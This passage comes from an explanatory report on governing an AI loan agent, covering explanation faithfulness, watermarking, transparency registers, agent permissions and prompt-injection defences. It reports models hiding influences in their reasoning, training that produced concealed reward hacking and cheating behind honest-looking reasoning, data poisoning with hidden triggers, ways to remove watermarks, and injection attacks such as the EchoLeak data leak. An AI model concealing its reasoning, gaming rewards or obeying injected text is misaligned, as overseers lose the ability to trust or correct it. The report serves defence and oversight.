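An operator can also manipulate explanations so that a biased model appears to rely on harmless factors.

### When the explanation is the model's own writing

Attribution works best with a short list of inputs, such as income and debt. The lender's agent reads a conversation of thousands of tokens, and the usual explanation of its actions is its chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before answering. The lender could also ask the agent afterwards why it chose the net figure, but the agent would generate a new explanation, which might sound plausible whatever the real cause. The chain of thought is better evidence because the agent wrote it while working on the answer, though it can leave out factors that affected the choice.

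Researchers measure such omissions by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% in an earlier study by Chen and colleagues (2025).

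Young ran the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and a model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency.

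A keyword count found acknowledgements of an influence in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. A case summary that the lender's agent writes for the credit officer may therefore omit an influence that the reasoning mentions. This is a good argument for logging the reasoning wherever the vendor makes it available.

These rates are less precise than they look. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, agreement between classifiers was sometimes barely better than chance. A difference between 60% and 65% is therefore not a sound reason for a lender to choose one model over another.

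Planted hints are also artificial. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that nobody had planted, in tasks that included loan approval. They had a language model suggest factors that might affect decisions. For each factor, software wrote two versions of an application that differed only in that factor, and the model under test decided both. The researchers reported a hidden influence if approval rates differed significantly and the reasoning cited the factor in no more than 30% of the cases where the two decisions differed.

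Adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped cited religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it refused the loan, and wrote that good credit outweighed the ratio when it approved.

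Either explanation would look sound to an officer who saw only one version of the application. The influence appears only when the versions are compared, and the lender could run this comparison itself for any characteristic the law forbids it to use. The effects are small, and about a third of the hidden influences across all tasks and models had confidence intervals that included zero. The method can miss any factor that nobody thinks to test.

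### Editing the reasoning

A more direct test is to change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes too. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's reasoning and measures how they affect what comes next. It finds that how much the reasoning matters depends on the difficulty of the task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) separates necessity from sufficiency. A step is necessary if removing it changes the answer, and sufficient if it produces the answer by itself.

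To try this on the payslip, the lender could restore the agent's recorded context, change "net pay is the figure to use" in the reasoning to "gross pay is the figure to use", and let the model continue. If the agent still enters €2,150, that sentence probably didn't determine the entry. The test needs many repetitions, and a vendor's service may not let customers edit the reasoning.

### How training changes the reasoning

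Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high training score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

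Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also reports that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, so the reasoning looked cleaner while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which makes the penalty the likely cause. The run was small and no production model came out of it, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems. But a lender that trained its agent never to mention nationality in its reasoning would take the same risk, because nationality could still influence the agent's decisions.

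Training can make a model's stated reasoning unfaithful even without penalties aimed at that reasoning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers added a common penalty that discourages a model from drifting far from its original behaviour. The model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites work in which training that rewarded only correct answers cut faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

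OpenAI has more favourable results on the less demanding question of whether somebody reading the reasoning could detect misbehaviour. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) summarises 13 evaluations that Guan, Wang and colleagues ran there in 2025. Their score multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of good cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not noticeably reduce the scores.

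The two companies' findings are compatible because Google's penalty acted directly on the reasoning. Together they suggest the lender should use its agent's reasoning to look for problems, but shouldn't accept clean reasoning as proof that there are none.

Newer models may also show less of their reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models. Rates measured on older models are therefore a weak guide to the newest ones. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-authors asked developers to evaluate and report how well outsiders can monitor their models' reasoning. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, includes this kind of monitoring among 20 mechanisms for governing AI in use, but a second rater judged it less ready than Ansari had.

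### What interpretability adds

Interpretability research studies the computation inside a model, so it can check the model's written reasoning against that computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of carrying the 1. The researchers obtained satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

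Other methods change the model itself. Tutek and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's weights to make it unlearn the content of a single reasoning step, then checked whether its answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have relied on that step.

Such methods can help investigate a specific suspicion, for instance that an agent's summaries depend on an applicant's religion. They need specialist staff and access to the model's internals, and a mid-sized lender is unlikely to have both. They also don't yet produce anything the lender could put in a refusal letter.

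### What an explanation service stores and measures

In a deployed system, a separate service usually produces the explanations. The lender's service would receive each score with its inputs, compute the attributions and a counterfactual, and pass the main factors to the agent that writes the letter. It should do this when the decision is made, because the reference group and the software may change before somebody complains.

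Besides the input values and model version already in the log, the service has to store the explanation method and its version, the reference group, any random seed, the full list of attributions and the final text of the letter. Without the reference group, nobody could later work out why a letter named debt and not income.

The lender can then measure the quality of its explanations in several ways, and each leaves something out.

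| Measure | How the lender checks it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Add up the Shapley values and compare the total with the score gap | A poorly chosen reference group |
| Stability | Repeat with other seeds and near-identical applications | An explanation that is wrong every time |
| Agreement | Compare the rankings from two methods | Two methods with the same fault |
| Effect of named factors | Replace them with reference values and see how far the score moves | Effects of unrealistic combinations |
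| Counterfactual validity | Run the model on the changed application | Whether the applicant could make the change |
| Comprehension | Ask people what the letter means and what they would dispute | Whether the reason is true |

The last check needs people outside the company, since the lender's own staff already know what "debt-to-income ratio" means. *Statement 27* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires government agencies to test whether the intended audience can understand outputs, using diverse and representative test subjects.

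Pathak combines some of these measures into one score. Half of it depends on how much of the prediction the top few features account for, 30% on the agreement between SHAP and LIME, and 20% on whether similar decisions get similar explanations over time. An explanation with 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 on these would score 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.16 = 0.73, below Pathak's threshold of 0.90 for critical decisions. In an unnamed fraud-detection system with 98.46% accuracy, 23% of all decisions and 62% of those in the highest-risk category fell below the required threshold. Breaking results down by risk is useful because an average over all decisions can hide poor explanations for the refusals that matter most.

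The rest of the case study is less convincing. Pathak says the share of poorly explained decisions grew by 0.008 a week. That would add 0.42 over the year, almost twice the share the audit found. The score also rises with agreement and stability, but an explanation can have both without being faithful.

Explainability is harder to prove than the other principles so far. An auditor can check a model's version against a fingerprint and a refund against the payment processor's log, but there is no independent record of a model's "real reason" to compare with the letter. Every measure in the table therefore tests a substitute. An attribution also explains only the model's score, but an officer makes the decision and may have had other reasons or none.

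Even a faithful explanation can mislead. A letter that named low income as a main factor would pass every technical check in the table, even though the agent had entered the applicant's net income as her gross income.

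## Transparency to users and the public

A refusal letter gives one applicant the reasons for one decision. An organisation also has to inform people about the system itself, through notices, marks inside generated files, manuals, published model descriptions and public registers.

| Mechanism | Who receives it | When | Proof of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI use | An applicant who contacts the lender's agent | By the first message | Log entry with the notice's version and the time it appeared |
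| Mark in generated content | Anyone with software that can detect it | Whenever they check the file | Detector results on a sample of outputs |
| Instructions for use | The lender, from the supplier of its scoring model | Before first use and after each change | Signed receipt for a numbered version |
| Model or system card | Customers, researchers and the public | At release | Dated, archived copy |
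| Public register | Anyone who looks | Often after launch | The entry and its history of changes |

### Notices that a person is dealing with AI

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers ordinary chatbots as well as high-risk systems. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the information must be clear, accessible and available no later than the first interaction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain the duty in more detail. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, the guidelines are non-binding but should influence how national authorities enforce the rules.

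The duty to provide this notice falls on the lender if it built the agent, and on the seller if the lender bought it. A lender that bought its agent could still hide the seller's notice by redesigning the chat window.

The software can easily log the notice's version, its language and the time it was sent, so an auditor can search for conversations in which the agent's first message came before the notice. But a server log shows only that the notice was sent. On a small phone the keyboard might cover it, and a screen reader might skip it. The lender should test the chat on common devices after every redesign and keep the screenshots. It also needs to include a notice in the agent's emails, since some applicants never open the chat.

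### Marks inside generated content

DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes marking, which embeds a signal that software can detect, from labelling, which gives people a visible notice. Article 50 requires providers of generative systems to mark their output. Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A letter from the lender's agent to one applicant isn't published, so it needs no label under this rule, but the provider's duty to mark the text still appears to apply.

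Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Reed Smith says that providers don't have to mark content generated before 2 August. An auditor who finds an unmarked image therefore has to establish when the system made it, which is often harder without a mark.

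The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Slaughter and May reports that the code generally requires signatories to combine several kinds of mark, including signed metadata and imperceptible watermarks, because no single technique is currently enough.

To create signed metadata, the provider's software computes a fingerprint of the content and writes a short record of which system made it and when. It then signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone edits the content, its fingerprint no longer matches the signed one. Nobody can forge a valid record without the private key.

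Because the record is stored alongside the content, anyone can delete it and leave the picture unchanged. Metadata can also disappear when someone copies, reformats or re-uploads a file, according to Mondaq's summary of the draft code, and a screenshot doesn't carry it over. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news media, signatories agree to preserve existing marks where feasible and to forbid users from stripping metadata. This ban gives a provider grounds to close an account, but it won't stop a forger from removing the metadata.

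A watermark is part of the content itself. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) described a simple version for text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. A detector with the key counts the green tokens and computes

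z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens in the text, G the number of green ones, and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The result measures how far the count exceeds what chance would produce.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the agent writes a letter of 200 tokens. Without a watermark, about 100 tokens would be green. With 140 green tokens, z is 5.7, and about one in 100 million unmarked letters would score that high. If somebody then rewords the letter so that only half of the original token pairs survive, that half still has 70 green tokens, the new half has about 50 by chance, and z falls to 2.8. About three in every 1,000 unmarked letters would score at least that high, which is too many for an organisation that checks thousands of texts.

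Short texts are also hard to mark. A 25-token message with the same 70% share of green tokens scores only 2. Facts also leave the software little choice of wording, because a figure such as €2,150 has no synonym.

Image watermarks spread a faint pattern across the pixels. Designers try to make the pattern survive compression and resizing, but removing it deliberately is still fairly easy. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added enough random noise to drown out the pattern, then used a generative model to restore the picture. People who run a downloadable model on their own computers can often switch off the watermarking code.

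Providers can also keep a fingerprint or log of what they generate and compare suspicious content with it later. PLMJ describes this as a complement that does not satisfy Article 50 by itself.

These weaknesses mean that a valid mark is much better evidence than a missing one. If a loan applicant uploads a payslip photo that carries a signed record from an image generator, the lender has good reason to suspect a forgery. If the photo has no mark, the lender learns almost nothing, because a careful forger would have removed any mark.

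### Manuals and model cards

Article 13 requires the supplier of the scoring model to give the lender complete and comprehensible instructions for use, which must cover any changes to the system that the supplier planned in advance. The supplier can prove delivery with a receipt for each version, but a receipt from the lender's purchasing department doesn't show that any credit officer opened the instructions. If the instructions include a warning that the supplier tested the model only on salaried employees, a short test for officers that includes a self-employed applicant would show whether they know about this limitation.

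A model card is a shorter document for a wider audience. It describes a model's intended uses and reports its performance separately for different groups and conditions. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A system card covers the whole product, including safeguards and other software around the model. The difference matters for the lender's agent because the vendor's model card can't cover the lender's instruction template or payslip reader, either of which could cause the agent to enter the wrong income.

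ISO/IEC 12792, a 2025 international standard, gives organisations a shared vocabulary for such documents. It classifies the information they might disclose about a system's context, the system as a whole, its models and its datasets, and relates each item to the needs of different readers. It would help a lender compare two suppliers' documents item by item. But because it is a taxonomy, a supplier could use all its terms correctly and still disclose very little.

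### How much developers disclose

The best-known measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator records whether the company discloses a particular fact about its main model, such as the size of the training data or the policy for retiring old versions. Most companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six. Companies could respond to their scores and disclose more.

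The average score was 41. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14. Companies disclosed the least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. They often published test results but gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell whether a high test result reflects ability or memorised answers.

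The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The 2025 average of 41 is not directly comparable, because the researchers changed the indicators and scored some companies for the first time. They also made several indicators harder to satisfy, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Some of the decline is real, though, since AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

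The index also partly measures effort, since companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. A high score doesn't mean a model is safe or accurate. For a lender choosing a vendor, the individual indicators are more useful than the total, especially those on versioning and change logs.

### Public registers

Governments increasingly publish registers of the AI systems they use. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries across 23 types of information. All the registers name the system and the responsible organisation. Only the American register has a field for how people can appeal, and only the Dutch and American registers have one for risks.

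Completion rates can be misleading because registers have different numbers of fields. The American inventory has 21 of the 23 fields, and agencies fill in an average of 54.9% of them, the lowest rate in the study. Argentina's register is 100% complete, but it has only five fields. The average American entry therefore has 11 or 12 completed fields, more than twice as many as an Argentine one.

Systems missing from a register are harder to find. One approach is to compare the register with a second list. Das and Guha found 65 Norwegian records in a European collection and could match 48 of them to Norway's own register. The other 17 may be gaps in the national register, but they may also be listed there under different names or be systems it doesn't aim to cover.

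Since 2025, Britain has required central government departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools. The OECD counts 125 records and reports that the government met its target of covering all the tools that departments had identified by March 2025. The target would not cover any tool that departments had failed to identify. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) describes the British system as self-declared, with no review or verification. A senior official in each organisation is accountable for the accuracy of its records.

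In Australia, most federal agencies have had to publish an AI transparency statement since February 2025. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that very few statements had the clear, direct link that the responsible agency recommends. The researchers found no statement for 30 bodies that might be covered, although the agency considers them exempt. There is no official list of the bodies covered, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate that both the researchers and the agency would accept.

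The most detailed study, *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026), follows the American inventory over three years, during which it grew from 710 entries to 3,611. Because the 2024 file had no identifiers, Das, Vashistha and colleagues matched entries by title and description, linking 1,332 uses of AI between 2024 and 2025. Agencies had classified 272 of these as affecting rights or safety in 2024. By 2025, 44 of those were no longer in the top category, so their agencies didn't have to report on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals.

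Agencies reclassified 28 of those 44 directly as "not high-impact", a change they did not have to justify, and gave no reason for 18 of them. Another category did require a written justification, but the Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in that category. Even for high-impact systems already in use, agencies left the question about potential impacts blank in 44.9% of entries.

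Some answers also disappeared from the inventory. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs listed the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including patients' race or ethnicity, sex and age, but in 2025 it left those fields blank. Readers can't tell from the inventory whether the system had changed or somebody hadn't filled in the form.

### Keeping documents true to the running system

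Das and colleagues recommend versioned records and a stated reason for every reclassification. A company can also generate part of its documentation with the software it uses to release the system.

Suppose the supplier prepares version 4.3.0 of its scoring model. The release software runs the tests and stores the results together with the model file's fingerprint. It copies both into a template for the instructions, so nobody has to retype an accuracy figure. A person writes the sections about the model's purpose and limitations, and a named reviewer must confirm that they remain correct. If the fingerprint in the document differs from the model's, or the review is missing, the software stops the release. Once these checks pass, the supplier archives the document under the same version number as the model.

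The lender needs a similar process for its agent, because the agent's behaviour can change while the vendor's model stays the same. The lender's system card should list the versions of the model, instruction template, payslip reader and connected tools. A program can compare this list with the versions in the log every night. If the card lists template 18 and the log contains template 19, either the card is out of date or somebody released a change without approval.

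Automation keeps names and numbers correct but can't determine whether a description is still accurate. If the lender starts using the agent to summarise applications for credit officers, the stated purpose, "collects missing documents", will no longer be accurate, even though every version number may still match. The lender could catch some of these changes by watching for new kinds of tool call, but a person would have to review the rest.

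### When disclosure conflicts with other aims

Publishing more can cause harm. The UK government allows exemptions from its transparency records where disclosure could endanger health and safety, hinder law enforcement, damage commercial interests or help people to game a process. If the lender published the exact rule its agent uses to approve small refunds, fraudsters could tailor their claims to it. The Transparency Index gives credit for publishing a default system prompt, the standing instructions to a model, but an attacker could study it for weaknesses.

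Marking can conflict with privacy because a record of when and how somebody made a file may help identify them. PLMJ notes that the extra metadata the code recommends should contain no personal or commercial data.

Companies can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment, so outsiders need a way to check a refusal to disclose. The lender could publish the general refund policy, give the exact rule to an auditor, and record what it withheld, why, and who approved the decision. A public document should mark such an item as "withheld" instead of leaving it blank, so readers know it exists and can at least challenge the decision.

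### Does disclosure change what people understand or do?

In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from human staff or a chatbot. When the chatbot didn't identify itself, it sold as well as proficient staff. When it disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers became curt and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

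The disclosure clearly affected behaviour, although it's less clear that customers made better decisions, since the chatbot was equally competent either way. The experiment is also old, and people now have far more experience with AI. But it shows why a company might want a notice that is easy to miss. Disclosing later in the call hurt sales less, but Article 50 rules that out by requiring disclosure at the first interaction.

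Labels on written arguments seem to matter less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-generated messages about public policies. Some participants saw a label saying that an AI wrote the message, others saw one saying that a human expert did, and the rest saw no label. Among those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much the messages changed people's views.

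Long documents often fail at an earlier stage, because users don't read them. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child. The company would still have had a record of consent from almost all of them.

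Giving people information at the right time may help. In public discussions that British officials commissioned, BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* found that when the stakes were high, people thought it more important to get information before or during their contact with an algorithm. People said they wanted this, but the study doesn't show that they would read the information. The Government Digital Service studied in March 2026 whether Britain's published records improve public understanding and trust, but the summary on its roadmap gives no results.

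The lender could run its own experiment. Half of its applicants would see only the standard notice, "You are dealing with an AI system." The other half would also see "Our AI system read your payslip and entered a gross monthly income of €2,150. Is this correct?" The lender could then count how many people in each group corrected a figure, and have staff check a sample of payslips to count the remaining errors. The question would have given the applicant whose payslip showed €2,900 a chance to correct the figure before the model scored her.

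## Security: identity, permissions and protected components

Logs, explanations and public notices are only as trustworthy as the system behind them. If an intruder replaces the scoring model's file, the lender will keep sending refused applicants explanations that accurately describe the wrong model. The lender and its suppliers need to protect several kinds of component.

| Component | What an attacker might do | Main protection |
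|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copy the scoring model, or swap in one that favours certain applicants | Restricted storage and signed files |
| Training data | Plant examples that give the model a hidden flaw | Records of where the data came from |
| Retrieved data | Change the income guide, or hide instructions in a payslip | Limits on who can edit it and on what outside text can influence |
| Prompts | Rewrite the agent's instructions, or read them to learn its refund rules | Version control and review |
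| Logs | Read applicants' finances, or delete traces of a theft | Separate access rights and outside checkpoints |
| Tools | Pay refunds, send letters, change applications | Grants that the tool itself checks |

Misuse of a tool does immediate damage that will show up in the payment processor's records, but damage to training data can stay hidden for years. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 planted documents were enough to give language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters a hidden trigger, however much clean data surrounded them. The trigger only made the models write gibberish, but a test that didn't include it would have missed the problem.

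### Permissions by role and by attribute

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that person or program may perform the requested action. An agent complicates both because it is a program that acts for a person.

Role-based access control attaches permissions to jobs. Everyone with the role of credit officer may issue refunds, and an auditor can check this by reading a list of roles and a list of people. But the permission is coarse, since any officer can refund any applicant. Attribute-based access control instead applies a rule to the facts of each request, for example:

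allow if role = credit officer, and the case belongs to this officer, and sum ≤ €500, and sum ≤ fees paid

This restricts access much more but is harder to audit, because the people who can refund a given applicant change whenever somebody reassigns a case. The rule also depends on the case assignment data, so an officer who can reassign cases can give himself the permission.

Both approaches have trouble with agents. Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that existing systems judge each request without any memory of earlier ones. Two €450 refunds to the same applicant would each satisfy a €500 limit, even though they total €900. Reading a bank statement and writing to an outside address may each be acceptable, but together they can leak the statement. The check needs a running total to catch the first problem and a record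 of what the agent has already read to catch the second.

Existing systems also tend to look only at the latest caller. This leads to the confused deputy problem, in which somebody with few permissions gets a program with many to misuse them. Suppose the agent may refund up to €500 in any case, while a trainee may refund up to €100 in her own cases. If the payment system sees only the agent, the trainee can use it to send €500 to anyone. Tallam's remedy is to allow only what both may do:

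effective permissions = trainee's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

In this example, that leaves refunds of up to €100 in the trainee's own cases. If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the set of permitted actions can only shrink further. In Tallam's reference implementation, this narrowing worked correctly in every trial, and each decision took less than ten microseconds. Tallam has not yet tested the full design on a live agent benchmark.

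### One refund, from request to payment

Suppose credit officer 114 asks the agent to return a €450 fee in case 20790. The agent's software has already proved its identity to the lender's identity system and holds a credential that expires after an hour. The officer signs in and confirms the refund. The software then asks an authorisation server, which the agent does not run, for a grant. The server checks that both the officer and the agent may make this refund, and signs a token with these contents:

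| Field | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent, with its public key | Use by a program that lacks the matching private key |
| Acting for | Officer 114 | A payment that nobody can trace to a person |
| Valid at | The payment system | Use of the token at the mail server |
| Payee | The account on file for case 20790 | Payment to someone else |
| Sum | €450.00 | A larger refund |
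| Expiry | Five minutes after issue | Use of a token stolen last week |
| Identifier | A unique number, good for one payment | A second refund |

The software sends the token to the payment system with the refund request. The payment system verifies the signature and compares every field with the request before it pays. If the agent requests €4,500 or a different account, the payment fails, whether the cause was a software fault, a model error or an attack. The identifier works only once, so the system won't pay twice if the request is repeated. It should respond to a repeated request with the result of the first payment, so the agent can safely retry after a dropped connection.

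*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) forbids giving a language model any credentials, since text the model reads could manipulate it into revealing them. The surrounding software attaches the token after the model has chosen an action, so the model never sees it. The paper also calls fixed API keys, the long-lived passwords that many programs still use, an "antipattern" for agents, because such a key doesn't identify who is using it and is hard to replace.

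The officer's click in the agent's chat window does not grant permission. Zhao illustrates this with constructed records of an agent that emails documents. For one email, the agent's log contained a confirmation under the user's name, but the authorisation server had logged no matching grant. The records showed only that the interface had logged a confirmation. An auditor checking the refund would therefore need the server's record of the grant as well as the agent's log and the payment processor's record.

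Racioppi writes that "constraints bound authority, not judgment." If officer 114 misreads the file and approves a fee refund that the lender doesn't owe, every check passes, because the grant covers only the officer's permission to approve refunds.

For routine refunds, Racioppi proposes a standing permission called a mandate. A responsible manager signs a document that lists the tools the agent may use, the permitted values, a total limit and an end date, and the software blocks everything else by default. For example, the lender might allow refunds of up to €50 each and €1,000 a day. An attacker who took over the agent completely could then pay out at most €1,000 a day through it, and the lender could support that claim much more easily than a claim that nobody can take over the agent.

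The authorisation server becomes a target in turn, because anyone who controls it can issue valid grants.

### OAuth and the current rules for agents

Most of this builds on OAuth, the standard that lets a person give an app access to a calendar without handing over the password. OAuth has four roles. At the lender, the officer is the resource owner, the agent's software is the client, the payment system is the resource server, and the authorisation server issues tokens. (Strictly, the lender owns the money, and the officer acts for it.)

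An ordinary OAuth token carries scopes, which are broad permissions such as "create refunds". The client can use it for many transactions, so a thief who steals it can choose the amount. The Rich Authorization Requests extension allows a token to specify the payee and the amount. *Transaction Tokens*, from the internet standards body IETF, describes tokens that carry the identities of the user and the software through a chain of services inside an organisation. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the broad token for a transaction token at the first service, because nobody can reuse a transaction token with a changed amount.

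A separate draft by Rosomakho, who also co-wrote the agent draft, would let the payment system require authorisation for a specific transaction. The approver can be someone other than the user named in the original token. A lender could then require a supervisor to approve large refunds without giving the officer's agent a supervisor's permissions.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to software. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026), dated 28 July, makes authorisation optional, so a tool can comply with the protocol without checking permissions. If a server does support authorisation, the client must name that server when requesting a token and include the token in every request to it. The server must reject tokens issued for anyone else, and must not pass tokens on to other services. Without that last rule, a calendar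 tool could forward the agent's token to a payment system.

Tying a token to one server works only if the authorisation server supports the feature, according to the security considerations of the Model Context Protocol (2026). The protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists the confused deputy attack first because servers that relay requests to other services are exposed to it.

Permissions can also build up. If the agent lacks a scope halfway through a task, the server returns the name of the missing scope, and the client requests a new token with the old scopes plus the new one. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that long tasks may need additional privileges as new information becomes available. This is reasonable for usability, but by the end of a long task the agent could hold every permission that any step needed. Under least privilege, the principle that a program should have only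 the access its current task requires, the agent would drop the extra scope as soon as the step is finished. A "create refunds" scope also does not restrict the payee or the amount, so the lender has to add those limits itself.

The agent draft is a work in progress and is not binding. The IETF's working group on workload identity adopted it, and Kasselman and colleagues now continue it under the new name draft-ietf-wimse-aims. It requires tamper-evident audit records with a minimum set of fields. Zhao points out that these fields include the requested action but not its arguments. A lender that recorded only the required fields could log "refund, allowed" without recording how much the agent paid or to whom.

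In December, OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published a list of agent risks that includes goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, and weaknesses in the supply chain (OWASP, 2025). The list is useful for deciding what to test because it gives real cases for several of these risks, including leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. Ticking off its headings is weak evidence that a system is secure, since a claim to have addressed tool misuse could refer to anything from a paragraph in a policy to the refund grant described above.

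### Why a model can't guard its own tools

Prompt injection is an attack in which text supplied to a model as data changes what the model does. The lender's agent receives its standing instructions, the officer's request and the applicant's documents as one sequence of tokens. The model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, so it can treat text in an outside document as an instruction. In the EchoLeak case, which OWASP cites, hidden text caused Microsoft's Copilot assistant to leak data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that developers may never fully eliminate the problem.

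The lender could add "never pay a refund without an officer's approval" to the agent's instructions, and the agent would usually comply. But an attacker's text reaches the model by the same route as the rule, so it can affect whether the model applies it. A second model that approves each action has the same weakness if it reads the same documents. The payment system's check on the grant is safer because it doesn't use a language model.

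Filters are meant to detect malicious text before the agent reads it. They are easy to add and stop crude attempts, but they make the agent less useful when they block harmless documents. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks such as handling email and bank payments. In their tests on GPT-4o, a detector cut the rate of successful attacks from more than half to under a tenth. It also raised so many false alarms that the agent finished only about 40% of ordinary tasks, compared with about 70% without it.

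Those attacks were fixed in advance, but a real attacker can adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned their attacks to each of 12 published defences, including filters and specially trained models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. An attacker can also keep trying, and a filter that stopped 99% of attempts would still have a 63% chance of missing at least one in 100 independent tries.

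The alternative is to accept that the model may read hostile text and to prevent that text from influencing which actions the system takes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that uses two models. One sees only the trusted request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted documents but has no tools and can only return values. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks it against written rules before calling a tool.

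For the lender, the first model would write a plan to read the payslip, extract the gross income and enter it in the application. The second would read the payslip and return a number. An instruction in the payslip to issue a refund would have no effect, because the plan contains no refund step. A rule could also require the payee's account number to come from the lender's own records, so that a value from an applicant's document could never reach that field.

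CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and typically used nearly three times as many tokens. That is a far better trade-off than the detector's, though the underlying models differed. Part of the drop in completed tasks comes from those in which the agent has to read a document to find out what to do next. A request such as "do whatever the applicant's email asks" is hard to plan in advance, and it is also the kind of request an attacker would exploit.

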